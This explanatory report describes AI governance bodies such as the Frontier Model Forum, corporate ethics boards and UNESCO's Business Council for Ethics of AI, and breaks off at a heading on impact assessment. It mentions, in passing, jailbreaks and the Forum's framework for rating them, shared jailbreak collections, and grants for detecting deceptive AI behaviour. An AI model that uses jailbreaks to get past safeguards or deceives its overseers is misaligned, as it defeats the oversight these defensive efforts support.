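# AI developers in governance bodies: the Frontier Model Forum, corporate AI ethics boards and UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI

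## Which governance bodies do AI developers join, and what powers do they have?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments supply part of it, and the companies that build the most capable systems supply another part, largely through bodies they founded, fund or sit on. The best known of these bodies are the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), some companies' own ethics boards, and the Business Council for Ethics of AI (the Business Council). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. The Business Council is an initiative of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies also signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the September 2026 accord),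 a set of safety promises, with President Trump.

Participation in these bodies is voluntary, and none of them is a regulator. They differ a good deal in what they can make a company do.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the July 2023 launch announcement, counted only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that covers little more than the single most capable model. The Forum later relaxed this definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model released in December 2026 therefore has to beat the best of December 2025, so a company can be most of a year behind the leader and still qualify. The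 Forum chose the wider definition to bring in more organisations.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), an early example, lists steps that companies said they would take to develop generative AI safely, securely and openly. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

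Companies have promised to write a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer picks a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and decides in advance what level of capability would worry it. It then tests new models and, if one reaches that level, tests further, adds protections or holds the model back. Companies that signed up at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) committed to keeping risks below predefined thresholds and to giving named people the responsibility and resources for doing so.

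All of this is self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Business considerations for the trustworthy responsible and ethical development of AI* treats self-regulation as one of four pillars of AI governance, alongside principles, regulation and technical standards. The United States now relies heavily on it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would keep a self-regulatory framework for the major developers after the September 2026 accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump told reporters the companies are "really going to be policing each other".

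### Who creates, staffs and pays for each kind of body

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that competing AI companies created and fund through membership fees. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue for the 2025 financial year as $3 million and lists six board members, one from each member company. Four of the six have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. No government, university or consumer group has a seat on the board, although outside experts join some of the Forum's working meetings.

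An AI ethics board is a standing group that a company creates to review its AI work for harm and to advise or decide on that work. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board more broadly, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Members can be employees or outsiders, and the board can be a separate legal entity tied to the company by contract. Either way, the company normally funds the board and writes the charter that sets what it may review.

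UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI grew out of the agency's efforts to persuade companies to support its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021. Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica co-chair the Council. In *AI Ethics*, a press release of February 2024, UNESCO gave it three tasks: strengthening technical skills in AI ethics, designing and applying a tool for assessing ethical impact, and contributing to regional regulation. The release mentions no fee or budget, so it is unclear who pays for the work.

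UNESCO, an intergovernmental organisation with 194 member states, founded the Business Council for Ethics of AI, but this does not give the Council a government's powers over its member companies.

### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

A useful way to rank powers is to ask how far a body can move a company that disagrees with it.

The weakest power is to advise. Microsoft's AETHER committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leadership on the challenges and opportunities of AI, but the leadership can reject its advice. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually cannot force the board of directors to do anything, so its influence depends on access, good relations and directors who already care about risk.

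Publishing is a stronger power, because it lets outsiders such as journalists and legislators judge a company against a written standard. The Forum issues briefs and technical reports, including a May 2025 brief on when a model's biological capabilities may call for closer assessment or stronger safeguards. But a body run by companies also chooses what to leave unpublished. In a March 2025 brief, the Forum set out three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some for nobody outside the company. There are decent reasons for the third tier, since detailed test results can help people do harm, but it still gives developers a large say in what the public can check.

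Some bodies can make decisions that the company must follow. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but these do not cover whether Meta may train or release an AI model.

The fourth power is to block something the company wants to do, whether or not the company asked for advice. For an AI developer, the most obvious time to use it is before the release of a new model, when a delay can cost a great deal of money. Schuett and colleagues list a veto over deployment, or at least a right to delay it, as a power that a company could give its ethics board. The Forum has no such power over its members, but it requires each member to show that its own internal reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release.

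The strongest power a governance body can have is to punish its members. In American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine a stockbroking firm or expel it from the business. No body of AI developers has a comparable power. The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices, advance the science and share information, and do not include enforcement. The September 2026 accord also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that a company in breach would answer to public opinion and its own conscience.

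A weakness of the ranking is that it compares how strong each body's powers are but leaves out their scope. A committee that can only advise, but advises on every model a company builds, may matter more than a tribunal that makes binding decisions on a narrow class of disputes.

### Which companies belong to which bodies

The table covers eight large American companies as of early December 2026. Seven are known for AI models or services built on them, and the eighth, Nvidia, is best known for the chips others use to train models. SpaceX is listed because it now includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes Musk as SpaceX's representative at the accord meeting, while Mascellino lists him under xAI.

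| Company | Forum member | Business Council member | Own oversight body | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Not on known lists | Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Not on known lists | DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (2023) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Not on known lists | Safety and Security Committee of the board (2024) | Yes |
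| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, co-chair | AETHER committee (2023) | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not on known lists | Oversight Board, for social media content (2023) | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Not on known lists | None confirmed | No |
| Nvidia | No | Not on known lists | None confirmed | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Not on known lists | None confirmed | Yes |

The evidence is stronger for some of the four columns than for others. The accord column is firm, since Trump published the signatures. The Forum column is nearly as firm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, which the Forum announced as later members, and there was no sign of a seventh member by early December 2026.

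The Business Council column is less certain because there seems to be no complete public list of members. Quanam (2026), a consultancy whose chief compliance officer is vice president of the Council's chapter in Uruguay, names Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, Lenovo, Grupo Bimbo and Telstra, "among others". One of the eight companies could be among those others, though a frontier developer's membership would probably be public knowledge. The Council was small at first. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, was only the sixth organisation to join, according to Mobile World Live's *Telstra first in Australia to join UNESCO ethical AI panel*.

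The column on companies' own bodies is the least certain. Its dates show when a body was created or was on record, and the body may work differently today. "None confirmed" means that a body may exist but none was confirmed. The column also includes different kinds of bodies. Anthropic's trust elects some of the company's directors, OpenAI's committee consists of directors, and Microsoft's committee advises executives.

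No company fills all four columns. Microsoft is the only one of the eight on the Business Council, and the other members Quanam names include a software seller, a computer maker, a bakery group and two telecoms operators. Most of these firms use AI or build it into products, and few would count as frontier developers. Such a body might do useful work on how a bank or a phone company buys and deploys AI, but it is badly placed to influence how Anthropic or Google trains its next model.

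The Forum and the accord have much the same purpose, but their membership only partly overlaps. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which is very close to the first of the Forum's mandates. Each group has six members, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both. The Forum's other members are Microsoft and Amazon, and the accord's other signatories are Nvidia and SpaceX.

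It is unclear why Nvidia and xAI are not members of the Forum. The Forum admits only companies that meet its conditions, so they may never have applied or may not qualify. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported in July 2026 that more than thirty companies had joined the Nvidia-led security alliance, but not the three best-known makers of closed models, whose inner workings are kept private by their developers. This looks like a commercial split as much as a disagreement about safety, but it does not explain why Nvidia is not a Forum member.

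The accord may also change the third column for Nvidia and SpaceX. Its signatories accepted that an independent board committee should oversee their safety controls and receive the auditors' reports. If the companies keep that promise, each of the six will have some sort of oversight body.

### Would the company have acted differently anyway?

A governance body's influence on a developer matters more than the developer's membership, which is easier to record. The body has influence if the company would have acted differently without it. For example, an ethics board makes a difference if a developer delays a risky model because the board objected, but not if the developer had already decided on the delay before the board approved it. The board's minutes might look the same in both cases.

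The test is hard to apply, mainly because of self-selection: companies choose whether to join, and those that do differ from those that stay out before the body has done anything. Suppose five careful developers score 80 out of 100 for safety practice and five careless ones score 40. If the careful five form an association that does nothing to improve safety, its members will still outscore non-members by 40 points.

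The Forum's entry rules are sensible, but they make it harder to tell whether membership improves a company's safety practices. An applicant must already acknowledge in public that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must have disclosed its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay a release and that it supports outside research. Members therefore have a record of safety before they join, and that record should not be counted as the Forum's achievement.

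Selection can also make a body look less effective than it is. A company under heavy criticism may join for cover, which critics call ethics washing. Members would then look worse than non-members even if the body did them some good. A body can also influence companies that never joined it. Anyone can read the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports, so an outsider that follows them will close the gap with members and make the Forum look less effective than it is.

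Comparing a company before and after it joins removes only some of this difficulty, because the White House commitments and the Forum both date from 2023, and the Seoul commitments followed in 2024. If a member publishes a safety framework after that, the cause could be the Forum's reports, the promise made in Seoul, worried customers or the company's own staff, and the document will rarely show which.

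Better evidence comes from recorded disagreements between a body and a company that show which one gave way. It can also come from things a company could not do alone. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes as the first of its kind. A common body makes such sharing much easier, though the six rivals could perhaps have arranged it through separate contracts. The agreement is therefore more promising evidence than a member's safety record, provided that the companies have used it to pass on warnings they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

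## What does the Frontier Model Forum do?

The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement twenty months after the Forum was founded. Until then, it had mostly written guidance and funded research, and those two activities still make up nearly all of its publicly visible work.

### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

The four founders named Chris Meserole as the Forum's executive director in October 2023, three months after the launch. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to announcements on the Forum's *Publications* page.

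In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's membership page said that a company wanting to join needed a record on safety and evidence that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company also had to promise to take part in workshops and other activities, and to help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. If the three years run from the date of joining, the founders have been free to stop paying since July 2026. All four were still publicly backing the Forum's work that November.

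The page is less clear about what a member must do to stay. It phrases its safety conditions as duties of members, so the Forum could in principle hold a company to them years after it joined. But it describes no regular check on members and no procedure for expelling one. A company that joined with strict release reviews and later weakened them might keep its place as long as it kept paying and participating.

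The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists an operating board of executives from member companies, including Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders originally planned for some outside influence. In *Our purpose*, part of the Forum's launch text, they promised an advisory board to help guide strategy, and an older version of the Forum's governance page still included plans for a global advisory board. The current page describes only the operating board. The founders may have dropped the idea or decided that expert working groups could fill the role. Either way, no outsider appears to have a formal say in what the Forum works on.

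The Forum is also small. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If membership fees supplied all of the 2025 revenue and the six companies paid equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is very little for companies of their size. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending over the two years, and administration for most of the rest. Meserole is the only employee named on the current governance page.

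The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it does talk to governments. By the end of July 2026 it had published five written comments on US government plans and standards, and Meserole had testified to Congress. In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) promised not to advocate specific measures and spent much of his time on evidence. He argued that the newest models' skill at cyberattacks should not have surprised anyone. Researchers had forecast in early 2025 that scores on a hard software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models of early 2026 scored about 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%.

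Meserole also told legislators to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, instead of creating new ones. This may well be good advice, but it is hard to distinguish from advocacy.

### Guidance that members are free to ignore

The Frontier Model Forum's website lists five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear, AI security and safety frameworks. The cyber workstream is mainly about what attackers and defenders can do with AI, while AI security is about protecting the models and the systems companies use to train and run them. Nuclear seems to be the newest, since the December 2025 annual report lists only the other four.

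Between October 2023 and July 2026, the Forum published eighteen issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update, about one document every six weeks. A brief usually addresses one question, such as how to measure the computing power used in training. The two most recent, both from July 2026, are about testing models for dangerous capabilities in several languages and about AI agents that use biological tools. All five technical reports are about safety frameworks. They cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds, which safeguards to add, when to bring in outside assessors and how to manage the risk of cyberattacks.

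Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The same report links the frameworks to promises the companies made at the Seoul summit, so the Forum is only partly responsible for them.

The Frontier Model Forum's most practical guidance so far, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, came out in late 2026. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker serious help. To tell them apart, an assessor scores each jailbreak on four things: how much capability it gives the attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it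 is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into an overall tier. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compared the method to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

A shared scale for jailbreak severity would help a company decide what to fix first, and would let two companies compare jailbreaks without arguing over what "severe" means. The scale works only if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores, and the Forum is still testing whether they do. The Forum is taking public comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026. Executives from five members gave statements supporting the release. None came from Meta, but that is only weak evidence that Meta disagrees.

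No published membership condition requires a company to adopt a brief, a technical report or the rating method. The Forum seems comfortable with this, since eight of its eighteen briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title. Members do have to meet the entry conditions, take part and pay. Those who signed the information-sharing agreement also accepted limits on what they may do with the information they receive. These limits are the closest thing the Forum has to a binding rule of conduct.

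### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's second activity is funding research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. The initial money came from the four founding companies and several philanthropic supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

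The fund has made two main rounds of grants. In the first, twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. In the second, in November 2025, eleven recipients shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $470,000 each, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The Forum puts the total allocated at more than $10 million, perhaps because it counts other grants. Less than $2 million therefore seems to be left, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

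One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can give practical help when a virus experiment goes wrong. General knowledge of biology is easy to find in books, so testing troubleshooting gives a better idea of whether a model would help someone who runs into problems in the laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing models on bacterial threats. As of December 2025, these were still under review to check that publishing them would not help an attacker.

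The fund is probably the part of the Forum that most helps people outside its member companies. A regulator can run SecureBio's test on any model it can access, whatever the developer thinks of the result. The companies' money still influences which subjects are studied, and the grants tend to address threats that the Forum already works on. The funding is also modest given its sources, with $12 million over several years coming from four of the industry's richest companies and their philanthropic partners.

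### How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers. It covers three categories of information, which the Forum set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or training data that somebody has tampered with.
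- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including information about who is behind an attempt and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

Under the agreement, the information goes only to other member companies, not to governments, universities or developers outside the Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI and other members can still publish or report what they like on their own. The Forum's descriptions leave open whether every item goes to all six companies or the sender can choose who gets it.

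The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted purposes for using shared information, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. All nine relate to safety or security.

For example, engineers at a member company might discover that a certain style of request gets past their model's safeguards and produces help with computer attacks. This is a vulnerability that concerns a serious risk, so it falls within the agreement. If the same technique produced only rude jokes, it probably would not. The company may send a description and some examples through the Forum's channel, but it does not have to, because the agreement is voluntary.

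Suppose Company A shares examples of the flaw through the Forum. Company B's safety team tries them on its own model, finds that they work there too, strengthens the safeguards and adds the examples to its regular tests. Company B is permitted to do all of this, but it may not use the material to make its model a better programmer in general or to tell Company A's customers that they should switch. If Company B would have needed three months to find the flaw alone and the warning arrived in a week, its users are exposed to the risk for about twelve weeks less. A developer outside the Forum may have the same weakness but won't receive the warning through the Forum.

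The main difficulty with any such arrangement is that Company A has good reasons to keep quiet. Telling a rival about a flaw reveals where Company A's own product is weak and takes engineers' time. In return, Company A can hope that Company B will do the same one day.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this information had supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop practice documents and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a researcher or an attacker. Three months later it went further and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

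These statements are encouraging, but the Forum did not publish how many items members had shared, how many of the six had contributed, or how many flaws recipients had fixed as a result. The clearest examples date from when the Forum was still preparing the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and OpenAI published its reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This information was going to become public anyway, so the other companies mostly gained time and convenience. If members did share collections of jailbreaks on any significant scale, that would be much better evidence that the Forum changes what companies do.

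### Is the campaign against model copying about safety?

On 6 April 2026, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would start using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a plan to detect such attempts together and report them publicly.

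The copying relies on distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it by sending a very large number of questions to someone else's model and training on the answers, usually in breach of the terms of use. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable, so copiers prompt it to explain how it solved a problem, criticise a draft solution, or mark another model's work and justify the mark.

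The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in its February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, that ordinary users make all of these requests too. This makes copying hard to spot and gives the companies a reason to work together, because a campaign that looks like normal traffic to each of three companies might stand out once they compare what they have seen.

The accusations had begun more than a year earlier. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that it had taken components of ChatGPT. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

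The Forum argues that this is a safety problem because a student model can learn the teacher's abilities without learning its safeguards. Meserole testified in June that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI, which hackers linked to their governments could then use against the United States. He also said that if a company releases a distilled model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without safeguards. An article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that the US government has an interest, apart from protecting American companies, in keeping these capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

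The commercial motive for opposing distillation is just as plain. FDD calls distillation a significant business risk because many leading Chinese models are free or cost less than their American competitors. Whether distillation is considered acceptable also usually depends more on competition than on danger, so even a harmless model can be unacceptable if it is a commercial rival. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation that people in the field largely accept as legitimate, provided that the researchers are not building models to compete commercially with the company concerned. The Forum lists mathematics and science, coding, image processing and general reasoning as capabilities that copiers target. Each has dangerous uses, but together they are most of what customers pay for.

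The campaign probably has both commercial and safety motives, with the commercial one stronger. The three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even if distilled models kept every safeguard. The safety benefit could still be real, but it is limited, since *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the industry's own defences necessary but insufficient and argues for government action as well.

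Members risk little by sharing this kind of information, which limits what it shows about the Forum's influence on them. A company that reports a copying campaign protects its own revenue and admits no fault, whereas reporting a flaw in its own safeguards would help its rivals and expose a weakness. The April plan shows that competitors will use the Forum when their interests line up, but it is very limited evidence of whether they will report their own flaws.

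### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably. The hypothetical flaw at Company A shows why the difference matters.

| | When it happens | Who is involved | What Company A would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, before harm occurs | Developers and sometimes researchers, governments or civil society, in several directions | Warn the other members about the flaw |
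| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | The company notifies a public authority, usually because a rule requires it | Notify the authority if somebody used the flaw in a serious attack |
| Incident response | While the incident is unfolding | Mainly the company's own technical, legal and security teams | Block the attack, repair the damage and restore the service |

The March 2025 agreement covers only the first row. A company could share information freely with the other members and still have no duty to tell a government about a serious incident. It could also file every report the law requires but lack the staff or plans to stop the next attack.

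The Frontier Model Forum has another reason for wanting to keep information-sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. It argues that companies would sensibly share less if telling another company about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. It therefore wants near misses to go through voluntary channels, and mandatory reports to cover only events that meet a precise definition. In its view, very broad definitions would overwhelm officials with minor reports, and very short deadlines would produce reports from companies that had not yet worked out what went wrong.

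Much of this is sensible, but it would also suit the companies that pay for the Forum, since it limits compulsory reporting and leaves the rest to their discretion. The Forum also recommends that the companies required to report have input into the definitions. Some input is hard to avoid, because officials need the companies' technical knowledge to write workable definitions. But the advice leaves a gap, because a regulator would see a pattern of near misses at one company only if the company chose to disclose it, and such a pattern may be the best warning of a disaster.

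### A trusted channel or a closed club?

Critics object to the Forum because it cannot punish a member, publishes little about what its members do, and lets them choose its agenda. Similar objections have lately been raised against AI self-regulation in general. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Stan also listed Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics. Neither was talking specifically about the Forum.

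The Forum argues that its information-sharing channel should be narrow because engineers will not describe their own model's weaknesses if the description might reach a regulator, a court or a competitor's sales team. A small group with agreed rules on how information is used can exchange details that would be dangerous to make public. Limiting the subject matter also means that warnings reach people who can act on them, and that important warnings do not get lost among trivial ones. On this view, sanctions would do harm because a member that feared punishment would share less.

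This is a good answer to the demand for sanctions when it comes to information sharing, but a weaker one for the rest of the Forum's work. Members could follow a binding rule on testing without revealing any secrets, but they have chosen not to make the Forum's testing guidance mandatory.

The defence only partly answers the complaint about secrecy. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts review the Forum's cyber material before publication because careless papers could help attackers. That risk justifies withholding the details of a jailbreak, but the Forum could still publish the number of warnings, the number of members that sent at least one and the typical time to a fix without describing any flaws. Outsiders would learn more about the Forum's value from those three figures than from another brief on best practice.

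The objection to the Forum's agenda is the hardest to judge. The entry rules mention risks to society as well as to public safety, but the Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks. It pays little attention to harms such as discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. This focus is defensible because the developers have rare expertise in what their models can do, and other bodies already work on discrimination and employment. The Forum has also published at least one brief on a broader question, in January 2026, about whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Still, six companies chose the agenda, and the outside advisers who might have questioned it do not seem to have taken up their seats.

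The Forum has also been slow to carry out part of its original mandate, to share information among companies, governments and other interested groups. In February 2026 it planned a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working to bring in other companies and exploring what it might share with governments. The US government has been no quicker. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a national centre where AI companies and federal agencies could exchange warnings, but in February 2026 an official said there was no timeline for setting it up. The Forum's closed channel may be a poor substitute for such a centre, but it is one of the few channels currently working.

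The Forum's membership and formal powers do not appear to have changed in the second half of 2026, although the rating framework moved it closer to setting technical standards. A bigger change may come from a separate standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's four founders, reportedly plan to launch by early 2027. It would have rules on testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Forum has already published guidance on all three subjects or closely related ones, but the three companies have evidently decided that guidance is not enough.

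## What does UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI do?

The Business Council also works through guidance, but bases it on a text that governments adopted, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation covers a wide range of issues, including mass surveillance and the carbon footprint of AI systems.

### What governments agreed in 2021

All 193 countries that then belonged to UNESCO adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. It is not a treaty, and under the published text (UNESCO, 2022) countries apply it voluntarily, through laws or any other measures they think necessary.

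The Recommendation rests on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more concrete, covering proportionality, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public understanding of AI, and the involvement of many groups in governing it.

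Much of this is too general to settle a dispute, since a company could sincerely call almost any product fair and sustainable. But some provisions are specific enough that a company could clearly break them. Under these, nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour. As a rule, nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to AI. People should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision.

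UNESCO has no authority over companies, so the Recommendation works mainly through governments. Under it, governments should investigate harm from AI and see that victims get redress, make companies disclose and combat stereotypes in what their systems produce, and settle who is liable when a system goes wrong. They should also encourage companies to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer. A few provisions address companies directly, including one on due diligence, which means identifying and addressing possible harm to people's rights. Even these become legal duties only if a government writes them into law.

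*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reports that more than 70 countries are implementing the text. Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana drew on it for their national AI strategies.

Through the Business Council, UNESCO works directly with companies, which is quicker than waiting for legislation. But this leaves out governments, the only parties that could compel a company to do anything.

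### How the Council began and what it produces

The Council began as a regional project. The Guardian Nigeria's *Promising future, responsible challenges of Generative AI* describes the third webinar of what was then UNESCO's Ibero-American Business Council, with speakers from Telefónica and Microsoft, now the Council's co-chairs. The Council is still most active in Latin America. CAF, the region's development bank, leads the work there, according to Telefónica's *A digital and sustainable economy through artificial intelligence*.

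Strengthening skills has the clearest public record of the three tasks that UNESCO gave the Council. In October 2024, companies from the Council met for a panel in Montevideo during a ministerial summit on AI ethics. UNESCO (2024) reported that the panel included Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, Lenovo and the GSMA, the trade association for mobile network operators. They called on governments and other companies to publicise training, support the people who take it and connect them with jobs. Each of the five also offered something it already had, such as Microsoft's AI courses, Salesforce's free training platform and Lenovo's project that uses AI to translate sign language.

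These offers may well have helped people, but they are poor evidence of the Council's influence, because the companies had developed the tools anyway. Companies that sell AI also benefit when more people learn to use it. Telefónica's responsible AI principles are weak evidence too. Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit* dates them to 2018, three years before the Recommendation, so the company was evidently interested in the subject before it joined any UNESCO body.

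The main development of 2026 was a national chapter in Uruguay, the first in Latin America. Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council* describes the chapter as a platform to connect businesses with universities and public authorities. However, according to Quanam, all five seats on the board that took office in March went to people from companies or an industry body: Quanam itself, Microsoft, the telecoms operators Tigo and Antel, and the national chamber of information technology. The chapter planned to make AI ethics part of everyday business, teach AI skills and turn Uruguay into a model for the region. It set no public targets for judging whether it had met these aims.

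The Council's task of contributing to regional regulation could be its most important work, since several Latin American governments are still writing their AI policies. This task also gives companies a commercial reason to join, because members can advise under UNESCO's name on rules they will later have to follow.

In a foreword to the 2026 study, UNESCO's assistant director-general Lidia Brito called the Council a "vital platform for companies to exchange real-world experiences". Such a platform can spread good practice among companies that want it, but has little influence over the rest.

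### Members of the Council and signatories of the 2024 agreement

Press reports have confused the Council with an agreement that eight organisations signed with UNESCO in February 2024 at a forum in Kranj, Slovenia. Digital Watch's *Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo, among eight tech firms adopting UNESCO’s AI ethics framework*, for example, credits the signatories with developing UNESCO's assessment tool, a task that belongs to the Council. The confusion is understandable, because UNESCO described the agreement and the Council in the same press release.

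The eight signatories and the Council's members are different groups. Salesforce's membership resulted from the forum in Slovenia, and when Telstra joined the Council, it named Salesforce as an existing member. Telstra was the sixth organisation to join, but it would have been at least the ninth if all eight signatories had joined at the forum.

| Organisation | Signed the February 2024 agreement | Council member |
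|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, co-chair |
| Telefónica | Yes | Yes, co-chair |
| Salesforce | Yes | Yes |
| Lenovo | Yes | Yes |
| GSMA | Yes | Probably, as it took part in the 2024 panel |
| INNIT | Yes | Not confirmed |
| LG AI Research | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Mastercard | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Telstra | No | Yes |
| Grupo Bimbo | No | Yes |

The first five organisations in the table would make Telstra the sixth, which fits its announcement, although UNESCO has not confirmed the order.

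The agreement itself is two pages long. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that campaigns for freedom of expression, summarised it in detail. The signatories accepted that companies should:

- carry out due diligence to find the harmful effects of AI, and take timely steps to prevent, reduce or remedy them in line with national law;
- test a new system before releasing it;
- keep assessing the risks after release, because updates and further training can change how a system behaves;
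- make sure that their products meet safety standards and respect the Recommendation's values and principles.

In the Media Rights Agenda summary, the agreement mostly acknowledges responsibility, and its one specific commitment is to collaborate with UNESCO. UNESCO announced that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights, which seems much too strong. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions a deadline, a progress report, an inspector or a penalty, so nobody outside the companies appears to check whether they keep their word. The GSMA's signature is weaker still, because an association can make promises about its own conduct without binding the operators it represents.

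### An Ethical Impact Assessment, step by step

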